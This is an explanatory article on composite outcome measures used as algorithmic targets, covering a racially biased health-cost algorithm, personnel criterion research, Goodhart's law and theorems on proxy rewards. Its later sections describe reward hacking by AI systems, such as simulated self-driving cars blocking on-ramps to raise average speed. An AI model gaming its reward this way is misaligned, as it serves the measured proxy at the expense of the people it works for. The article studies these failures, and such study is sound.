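# Composite outcome measures as targets for algorithmic decisions, and how to test them against long-term goals

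## What a composite outcome is and what it is meant to fix

A composite outcome is a single target that combines several measured outcomes, usually as a weighted sum. A college grade average, for example, combines course grades weighted by credits. An algorithm that ranks patients, picks between two versions of a product or trains an AI model needs a measurable target, but the results its owners ultimately want are often slow to appear or hard to measure. A composite may cover more of those results than any single measure, though someone has to decide which outcomes to include, what scale to put them on and how much weight to give each.

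### From the goal to the label

A hospital system that runs a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments, may have fewer places than patients who might want one, so it has to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that health systems across the United States use for this decision. Several steps separate the hospital's goal from what the algorithm computes.

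The long-term goal is better health. Health has many dimensions, and as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, there is "no single, precise way to measure it". The hospital therefore chooses a long-term outcome, a later quantity that it can measure and that stands for the goal, such as the number of chronic conditions that flare up over the next several years. Because it can't wait years to fill this year's places, it looks for a proxy outcome already in its records. Health care costs are an obvious candidate, since sicker patients on average need and receive more care. Finally, the developers choose the label, which is the exact quantity that the model will learn to predict. In this case the label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The model predicts this from the previous year's insurance claims, and the hospital ranks its patients by the prediction.

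Each step in measuring health needs loses information. A count of conditions gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Spending doesn't capture the needs of sick people who cannot get to a doctor, which is why using it as the label understated the needs of Black patients.

The long-term outcome is also a proxy and deserves as much suspicion as the rest. Calling a composite "validated" means that it tracks a particular measured outcome. Suppose the hospital builds a better target and uses years of records to show that it predicts flare-ups very well. This shows that the target tracks recorded flare-ups, which is not the same as tracking health. A patient who never sees a doctor never receives a diagnosis, so the flare-up count and the new target may both miss that patient's illness, and comparing the two measures will not reveal the omission.

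### Two ways to build a composite

The outcomes can be combined either before or after the model makes its predictions. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. Let Y₁, …, Yₖ be the outcomes and w₁, …, wₖ their weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one.

An *index variable* combines the outcomes first, and a single model then learns to predict the result from a person's features x:

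C = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ, with prediction Ĉ(x)

An *index model* predicts each outcome separately and combines the predictions:

S(x) = w₁Ŷ₁(x) + w₂Ŷ₂(x) + … + wₖŶₖ(x)

Because no weight is negative, a higher value on any component never lowers the score. Requiring the weights to sum to one only fixes the scale, since doubling every weight would not change anyone's rank. Choosing a single label is the special case in which one outcome has a weight of one and the others have zero.

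The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which is used to prioritize homeless people for housing services, is an example of an index model. According to Watson-Daniels and colleagues, it adds up the predicted likelihoods of three outcomes over the following twelve months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Terminology varies. Obermeyer and colleagues call their proposed remedy an "index variable", but they describe it as combining a health prediction with a cost prediction, which sounds more like an index model.

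The distinction makes no difference for linear models. The invented figures below show this for three patients, two outcomes weighted one half each, and one feature, the number of clinic visits last year. Each prediction comes from a straight line fitted by least squares.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits last year | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost this year (thousands of dollars) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
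| Chronic conditions this year | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Predicted cost | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Predicted conditions | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Index model** (average of the two predictions) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Composite (average of cost and conditions) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| **Index variable** (prediction of the composite) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The general reason is short. Least squares turns a column of outcomes into a column of predictions by multiplying it by a matrix M, and M depends only on the features. Hence

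M(w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂) = w₁MY₁ + w₂MY₂

where the left side is the index variable's prediction and the right side is the index model's. The argument covers any method with such a matrix, regression splines included. It fails for methods that look at the outcome before deciding how to use the features. A decision tree, for instance, may split patients by age to predict cost and by blood pressure to predict conditions.

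Dollars and diagnoses have no common unit, so Watson-Daniels and colleagues standardise the separate predictions before combining them in an index model. They note that the choice of method influences the results, but their proof of equivalence omits this step. In the table, visits correlate strongly with cost (0.94) and more weakly with conditions (0.5). If an analyst standardises the two outcomes before fitting, each extra visit raises predicted cost almost twice as much as predicted conditions. If the analyst standardises the predictions instead, each visit raises both equally. The second method gives more influence to conditions, the outcome that visits predict less well, even though the written weights are still one half each.

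### Three uses that need different tests

The same formula can do quite different jobs, and evidence that it does one of them well may be worth little for another.

One use of a composite is as a label for ranking people, as in the care programme. The natural test is whether the people ranked highest go on to have the worst outcomes, preferably including some that the developers kept out of the composite for this purpose. But a composite can pass this test without identifying the patients who will benefit most, which is what the hospital wants to know and is a question about cause and effect. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems turn this into a prediction problem by assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit the most. This is often reasonable, but a patient close to death may rank first on every measure of need and gain little from another nurse coordinator,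 while a patient with fewer illnesses and uncontrolled diabetes could gain a great deal.

Decision-makers can also use a composite to choose between options in an experiment, such as two programmes or two versions of a website, by keeping the one with the better score. They then need to test whether options that improve the composite also improve the long-term outcome. Medical researchers face the same question with surrogates, the early outcomes from which they infer a treatment's later effect. A measure that predicts the long-term outcome across people may still fail this test. For example, sicker patients receive more care on average, so high spending on primary care is a fair sign of poor health. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises, and they increase spending on primary care and home help. A successful programme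 can therefore raise the same spending that indicates poor health when comparing patients. A hospital that compared programmes by how much they cut this spending could easily drop the better one.

Using a composite outcome as the reward that a system is trained to maximise places the greatest demands on it. Training favours whatever raises the composite, including methods nobody intended, so a relation between the composite and the goal that held in old records may no longer hold. Overoptimisation occurs when the composite keeps rising while the goal stalls or falls. A test for this use has to track the goal, or the best available measure of it, during training.

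Measures of people's job performance provide a precedent. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) notes that a measure's validity depends on its use. She warns that a measure that was sound in research may deteriorate once pay or promotion depends on it, because workers and supervisors then have a reason to game it. She cites Bartlett's 1983 finding that scores on the same measure, collected once for research and once for staff appraisal, were sometimes uncorrelated. Random error also matters more in some uses than in others. If researchers use a noisy measure only to find which hiring tests predict good work, then with a large enough sample they will choose the same tests, and the same applicants, as they would with a cleaner measure of the same thing. But if managers use the noisy measure to set pay, they reward and punish people for random error.

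### The criterion problem

That field is personnel psychology, the study of hiring and assessment at work, which met these difficulties long before anyone trained a model on insurance claims. Early in the twentieth century, employers had severe and obvious problems, such as accidents and workers quitting, and psychologists devised tests to predict them. According to Gottfredson, hundreds of studies had shown by mid-century that researchers took far more care over the tests than over the criteria, the measures of performance they used to check the tests. *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* (Dailey, 1990), a thesis that reviews the debate, quotes a 1946 complaint that psychologists regarded criteria as "either given of God or just to be found lying about". The difficulty of finding a good criterion became known as the criterion problem.

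In 1949, Robert Thorndike gave the field the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of a kind of selection or training. Every measure falls short of this goal, which he called "very complex and never completely accessible" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*). It corresponds to the long-term goal of an algorithm's owner. A hiring test can be compared with a criterion, but Gottfredson observes that there is generally no higher empirical standard to compare the criterion itself with.

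Psychologists have identified two ways in which a criterion can go wrong. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), written for a project on how the American armed forces select recruits, calls a criterion *deficient* if it leaves out or underrepresents important parts of what it is supposed to measure, and *contaminated* if it includes something that does not belong. The services had long judged their entrance tests by how well they predicted grades in training, and those grades could have both faults. They might leave out equipment handling that is crucial on the job, and, since they came largely from written tests, they might depend on verbal ability more than the job does. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives a simpler example of contamination,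 in which a supervisor learns that an employee did brilliantly on a reasoning test and therefore rates the employee's decisions more highly. The test then appears to predict performance partly because it influenced the rating.

Medical spending as a stand-in for health is deficient because it omits untreated illness, and contaminated because it rises with access to care. Composites mainly help with deficiency, since another outcome can cover part of the goal that the first one missed. They help less with contamination, because every added component brings irrelevant influences of its own, and if all the components depend on the patient having reached a doctor, adding more leaves that distortion in place. The National Research Council, following work by Brogden and Taylor from 1950, says that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictors. This should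 concern anyone who trains a model on rich data such as insurance claims, because claims contain many signs of who gets care easily, and a model that predicts spending well will use them.

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published a paper on rewards that don't match the goals they are meant to serve. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), remarks that people, like rats and monkeys, find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Mullainathan and Obermeyer echoed the title in a 2021 paper, cited by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, on the inequity of *predicting* A while hoping for B. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) replies that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward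 which looks inconsistent with the stated goal may be a sensible way to do so. If that is right, some mismatches between target and goal are deliberate compromises, which is a reason to write them down as explicit weights that others can dispute.

### One composite or several criteria

Dailey recounts a long dispute over whether success should be expressed as a single number at all. Toops insisted in 1944 that all prediction work needs one general success score per person. Brogden and Taylor wanted the score to measure a worker's contribution to the efficiency of the whole organisation, in money if possible. Ghiselli held that there is no general factor of job performance, even in the simplest tasks, so a sum of separate measures does not measure any one thing. Cattell similarly objected that ten men with two bottles of beer are not the same as two men with ten bottles. Guion allowed an exception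 for measures that correlate highly, because their composite does describe something uniform. Composites can also lose information. A grade average, for example, cannot distinguish a student who is middling at everything from one who excels at chemistry and fails at French.

Schmidt and Kaplan argued in 1971 that those who favoured a composite had a practical decision to make and thought of the criterion as economic worth, while those who favoured separate criteria also wanted to understand behaviour. They recommended doing both, by weighting the elements into a composite for the practical decision, whether or not they correlate, and analysing each element separately to understand behaviour. They also argued persuasively against the advocates of separate criteria that someone who has to choose between candidates will combine the criteria anyway, at least mentally, and the quality of the selection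 then depends on that person's private weights. Patricia Smith was not satisfied, and thought the choice should depend on the purpose, with a composite for an employer who wants a good all-round worker and separate criteria for one with specific needs.

Schmidt and Kaplan's view is the better one for an algorithm that produces a ranked list. A list has one order, so it needs a single number, but the components can still be kept separate for checking. Dailey combined five measures of how accurately 157 bank tellers handled cash, from customer complaints to shortages in the till, under four weighting schemes. One weighted all the measures equally, another favoured those that agreed most with the rest, and another favoured those that agreed least. The sample was small and the job narrow, but the resulting composites differed both statistically and in what they meant, and he needed the separate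 measures to understand how any of them related to the hiring test.

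## Theory: when combining outcomes helps and when it cannot

The simplest way to combine several outcomes into a single number for ranking is to average them. Whether the average follows the goal more closely than one outcome does depends on why each outcome differs from the goal.

### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Suppose an analyst has k outcomes, and each equals the goal plus two kinds of error:

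Yᵢ = G + S + Eᵢ

G is the long-term goal, S is the error that distorts all the outcomes alike, and Eᵢ is the error specific to outcome i. A hospital choosing patients for extra care might use spending, recorded diagnoses and days in hospital as its outcomes. All three are higher for patients who can easily get to a doctor, so ease of access contributes to S. A billing mistake that inflates spending but doesn't change the diagnoses contributes to Eᵢ for spending.

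Let G have variance 1, S variance s² and each Eᵢ variance σ², all independent of one another. The mean of the k outcomes is then

C = G + S + (E₁ + … + Eₖ)/k

Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, so C has variance 1 + s² + σ²/k. Its covariance with G is 1, because neither kind of error has anything to do with the goal. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

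corr(C, G) = 1/√(1 + s² + σ²/k)

The table sets σ² = 1. Its last column gives the part of a high scorer's apparent advantage that comes from shared error when all the variables are normally distributed.

| Components | Correlation with goal, no shared error | Correlation with goal, s² = 0.5 | Shared error's part of the advantage, s² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 25% |
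| 4 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 | 33% |

Without shared error, going from one component to four raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.89, and adding more components can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. With shared error, the same step raises it from 0.63 to 0.76, and adding more components cannot raise it above 0.82.

Any two components correlate at (1 + s²)/(1 + s² + σ²), which is 0.5 without shared error and 0.6 with it. An analyst who judges a composite by how well its parts agree will therefore prefer the one with shared error. No analysis of the same outcomes can separate S from G, because S and G appear in them only as a sum.

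A composite improves when one of its components is free of the error the others share. Suppose the hospital replaces one of four contaminated outcomes with one that lacks this error, such as a blood test that a nurse takes on a home visit to every patient. With equal weights, the correlation rises from 0.76 to 0.81, which is about the limit that adding more outcomes of the original kind could reach. The best weights give the blood test two and a half times the weight of each other component and raise the correlation to 0.83. However, the blood test correlates at only 0.45 with the other components, while they correlate at 0.6 with one another. A scheme that favours the measures agreeing most with the rest, like one of those Dailey tried on bank tellers, would therefore give the blood test less weight than the others.

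This model assumes that every component reflects the whole goal. In the opposite case, the goal has several parts and each component covers only one. If the goal is the sum of m independent and equally important parts, and the composite measures k of them perfectly, its correlation with the goal is √(k/m). The composite's only fault is then deficiency, which each added component reduces. For a goal with four parts, the correlation rises from 0.5 with one component to 0.71, 0.87 and 1 as the others are added.

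### What selection does to the score

A hospital with few places cares less about the correlation over all patients than about the patients at the top of the list. If the variables are normal, patients who score C above average have an expected goal value C/(1 + s² + σ²/k) above average, and their expected shared error is s² times as large. With s² = 0.5, σ² = 1 and a single component, 40% of these patients' apparent advantage reflects the goal, 20% is shared error and 40% is the component's own error. With unlimited components, two-thirds reflects the goal and one-third is shared error. Averaging reduces only the components' own errors, so the proportion due to shared error grows as components are added.

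If the hospital enrols the top tenth, those patients average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the score, whatever the score contains. Adding components does find sicker patients, since their lead on the goal rises from 1.11 standard deviations with one component to 1.33 with four and 1.43 with unlimited components. But two equally sick patients may differ by one standard deviation in shared error, for example because one lives next to a clinic and the other two hours away. On a single outcome, the distant patient still ranks higher 31% of the time because of random error specific to that outcome. This falls to 16% with four components and to zero with unlimited components. A richer composite can therefore rank patients better overall while more consistently ranking those disadvantaged by the shared error too low.

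### When the weights matter

So far we have assumed that the components are interchangeable, so equal weights are best. Real components differ, and disagreements are usually about how to weight them. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, assembled evidence that the choice of weights often matters much less than people expect. He was writing about predictors of an outcome rather than composites of outcomes, but the arithmetic of weighted sums is the same.

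Dawes compared several ways of combining the same information: judgment by experts or students, random weights with only the sign fixed, equal weights, and regression weights tested on new cases. The figures below are correlations between each method's predictions and what later happened. A fifth comparison, on artificial shapes, has no figure for regression on new cases.

| What was predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
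|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat regression everywhere except in the large patient sample. Regression estimates its weights from the data, and in a small sample the estimates are unstable. According to Dawes, regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights, and the Illinois data had nine.

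The other reason is what Dawes, borrowing a phrase, calls a flat maximum: weights near the best ones give almost the same ranking as the best ones. He gives the example of X + 2Y and 2X + Y, two composites that disagree about which component deserves double weight. When X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the two composites still correlate at 0.80. More generally, if X and Y correlate at ρ, the composites correlate at

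(4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ)

This correlation is 0.93 when ρ is 0.5, so a bad choice of weights does little harm when the components rise and fall together. It drops to 0.5 when ρ is −0.5, and at −0.8 the two rankings are uncorrelated. Dawes accordingly limits his claim to standardised components that do not correlate negatively and whose direction is known.

He also discusses a case that resembles the problem of an algorithm's owner whose goal is distant. A graduate school would like to admit students who will one day achieve what he calls "professional self-actualization", which has no good definition and which nobody could assess for at least twenty years. He suggests adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation even though there is no outcome to fit weights to. This is sensible up to a point, but equal weighting does not reduce error that the measures share, and his evidence comes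 from short-term criteria that someone could check. He concedes that results for long-range criteria could differ, and says only that he has no reason to expect it.

A decision by the Denver police shows both a strength and a limit of equal weights. In 1974 the department wanted to change its handgun ammunition, and opponents called the proposed bullet needlessly destructive. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which properties mattered, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, the psychologists weighted the three properties equally. This led to a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and all parties accepted it. But the two risks were almost perfectly confounded, so equal weighting counted much the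 same thing twice.

Dawes adds in a note that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and probability of harm. Any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight, which is why a crude rule did so well. Among the eight, however, more stopping power always meant a higher probability of harm, so the choice between them depended entirely on the weights. The same thing happens in any thorough search. Good properties may go together across a whole population of options because some options are better overall. But once the search has removed every option that is worse than another on all components, the components conflict among the options that remain, and the result depends on weights that hardly mattered for describing the population.

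### Goodhart's law and its four types

Optimisation also causes the problems described by Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a pattern in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into four types. They analyse a single metric and note that several metrics follow similar dynamics, but what a composite can do differs considerably between types.

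*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect worked out above, in which choosing high scores also chooses high errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A coach who also measures speed and shooting will do better, and this is the failure that a composite reduces most directly. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it "cannot be avoided" as long as the metric is inexact. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score for the luck it probably contains. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate but doesn't change the ranking if everyone's score is equally noisy.

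The severity of the regressional effect depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal.

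Averaging gives only partial protection here. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. The average of four independent errors of this kind exceeds a given large x one-sixteenth as often as a single error does, but the chance still falls in proportion to 1/x³. The problem therefore appears at a higher level of selection, where an extreme error in one component is still enough to rank an option first. Capping each component before adding them up would address this better than adding a fifth component. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work by dropping the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This is useful for composites because a shared error, such as access to care, may well be related to health itself.

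In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to cases where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built to measure. A composite helps if its components fail under different conditions and someone notices when they start to disagree. A plain sum is less helpful, because a component that no longer tracks the goal can still outweigh the ones that do.

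*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric, or something that affects it, without changing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, gives a hypothetical example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Adding a word count, a paragraph count and a count of examples would add three components with the same flaw. A composite reduces causal failure only if the new components lie on the path by which an action affects the goal, which cannot be determined from a correlation.

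The fourth type, *adversarial* Goodhart, involves other people or systems with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A composite is harder to game if a high total requires manipulating every component. But a weighted sum lets a gain on one component make up for losses on the rest, so anyone gaming it can inflate whichever component is easiest, and the composite may be no harder to game than that component alone.

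### Effort moves to what is measured

A target can do damage even when nobody falsifies anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays for measured results and a worker who divides effort between several tasks. It starts from a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or good writing, so a teacher paid this way has a reason to take time from whatever the tests don't cover.

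Suppose the employer can measure only the teaching of basic skills. The best rate of pay per unit of measured result is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for the untested kind of teaching. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost to the teacher of working on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra work on the untested task raises its own cost. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate of pay for test results falls. It can fall to zero or below even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching one thing makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding test results does more good.

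Their first formal proposition covers an extreme case. A homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether it is careful. The contractor finds an hour spent on speed as burdensome as an hour spent on care, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to spend every hour on speed. The contractor doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work and, without a bonus, is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

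Adding a component helps here if it measures the neglected task reasonably well. But the general result is that the harder a task is to measure, the less strongly an employer should reward every measured task that competes with it for attention. Even ten accurate components don't solve the problem if nobody can measure an important eleventh task. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies, such as giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, or restricting the activities that draw effort away. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales while the managers of almost identical company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit incentive pay. In their reading, the franchisee's stake in the long-term value of the business, which a manager lacks, balances the short-term reward.

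*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects these models to the problem of specifying rewards for AI systems. The parallel is close, but an optimisation algorithm lacks the motivation that makes a fixed wage work, which is that a teacher will teach some creative thinking without being paid for it. If an outcome is missing from the algorithm's objective, weakening the rewards for the other outcomes slows the damage but does not make the algorithm protect the missing one.

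### Goals with missing parts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimiser pursues only part of a goal. In the model, people value L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser's target includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the optimiser keeps improving that target for as long as it can.

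They first prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would improve the target, so the process could not have settled.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which hitting the minimum is a disaster, which is not always the case. Loosely, the first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when people care less about further gains in an attribute the more of it they have. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to matter. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete target eventually pushes people's wellbeing below any given level, whichever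 attributes the target includes and however it weights them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. As a numerical illustration, suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of about 17.6. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero.

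| Attributes in the target | Total value when optimisation ends |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement quality and diversity | 17.3 |
| All four | 20.0 |

Each added component improves the final state, but the target with three of the four still ends slightly below the starting point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version with two attributes, the total follows the same pattern over time, rising at first, then levelling off and falling. Someone who stopped watching early would have concluded that the target worked. Old records would have supported the same conclusion if the four attributes had varied independently in the past, because the target with three of them would have correlated with the total at 0.87.

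Adding the omitted attributes to the target would solve the problem, but they are usually omitted because nobody knows how to measure them. The paper offers two other solutions. One is to forbid the optimiser to change the omitted attributes, so that any gain on a suitably chosen target is a real gain. The other is to keep revising the target so that it always contains the attributes people care about most at that moment, relative to the resources needed to improve them. This brings improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions. When the two solutions are combined, a target containing only two of the four attributes at a time reaches the best possible state, while a fixed target containing three does not. However, someone must still judge how much each attribute currently matters, including community well-being, which was left out because it is hard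 to measure.

The theorem concerns unlimited optimisation of a target that never changes. A company that ships hundreds of product changes, each chosen by the same score, is much closer to this model than a hospital that ranks patients once a year, because the hospital doesn't keep reallocating resources until an omitted outcome reaches its minimum.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Leaving outcomes out of a measure is sometimes harmless if there are few options to choose from. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict test for whether a proxy is safe. It calls a proxy and a true objective *hackable* if there are two policies (complete ways of behaving) where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true objective. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores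 higher on it never lowers the true objective.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 when clean. If the robot earns rewards for the attic and the bedroom only, the proxy is unhackable. If it earns a reward for the attic only, the proxy is hackable, because it rewards a clean attic more than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards all three rooms can also be hackable if its weights are too far from the rooms' true values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 and the robot earns 1 for each, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Equal weights therefore work when the components differ moderately in importance but fail when the differences are larger,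 even if no component is missing.

These safe cases exist because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can clean a room on some days and not others, the first safe proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic on 60% of days scores higher on that proxy than cleaning the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day, though the second is worth far more. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all those that randomise between actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true objective does or rank them all equal. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each action is taken in each situation. If the proxy and the true objective have different relative weights, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

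Adding components to a composite is therefore not enough, because the weights must also be exactly right. The theorem requires a finite number of situations and actions, but it holds however the environment works. If the choice is instead among a finite number of policies, such as five care programmes, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective always exists, but the proof doesn't show how to recognise it without access to the true objective.

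The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a tiny reversal the same as a catastrophic one, and it includes pairs of policies that would never arise in training. A hackable proxy may never be hacked, so the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety but does not show that a given composite will fail.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of a hackable proxy that is closer to how people choose targets. A designer picks a proxy because it correlates with the goal under ordinary behaviour. The definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. The proxy is hackable if fully optimising it can leave the true reward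 lower than it is under the base policy.

In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But in a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked a highway's on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so ordinary traffic contained almost no evidence of how average speed relates to commute times when they do.

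Their main theorem bounds the damage. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. The bound holds because the standardised proxy is the sum of r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A change in the mix can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward. The theorem requires that everything the new policy does also occurred under the base policy, because a correlation gives no information about behaviour that is absent from the data.

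A better composite helps here by raising r, which shrinks the penalty, but shared error limits how much it can help. The inequality also applies to the earlier example, because picking the top tenth of patients by score is a change in the mix with χ² equal to 9. With four components and no shared error, it guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations on the goal. With four components and s² = 0.5, the bound is −0.28, so no gain is guaranteed. With unlimited components and the same s², the bound is 0.03. Under normal variables, the true gains in the last two cases were 1.33 and 1.43. The whole difference between these gains and the bounds comes from assuming that the errors at the top of the list behave like those in the middle, which the correlation alone does not support.

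Laidlaw and colleagues recommend optimising the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty can be smaller when r is higher, so a better composite lets the optimiser move further from the base policy. But setting the penalty this way requires an estimate of r, which means measuring the true reward on at least a sample of ordinary behaviour. The bound also does not guarantee that there is a worthwhile improvement close enough to the base policy to be reached under the penalty.

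*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also corrects the proxy, using feedback to repair a faulty reward. It adopts a version of the same definition and proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, a policy that fully optimises the repaired reward achieves at least as much true reward as the reference policy. As with the revised targets of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the protection comes from information about the goal that the original components did not contain.

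## Re-analysing records with a different target

Old records are the easiest place to look for new information about a goal. An organisation can retrain its model on a different label, rank the people already in its files and see what later happened to them, without changing anyone's care. But because the old target, the new target and the test all come from the same files, they may share an error.

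### Accurate on cost, inaccurate on health

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that the commercial cost-predicting algorithm had given to primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and linked them to insurance claims and medical records. Their main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm did not use race as an input. For its care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

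The score worked as a prediction of cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs: $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group, and this score was close to calibrated on cost.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Their costs were similar because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For a given number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, and the difference was still $1,144 after accounting for which conditions they had. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and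 specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests late treatment.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, may contribute, along with distrust of the health system and the behaviour of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Whatever the causes, a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the gap.

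"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the effect of the bias on the care programme by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year the score was supposed to predict, which a model would not have, so no retrained model should be expected to match it.

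### Three labels for the same patients

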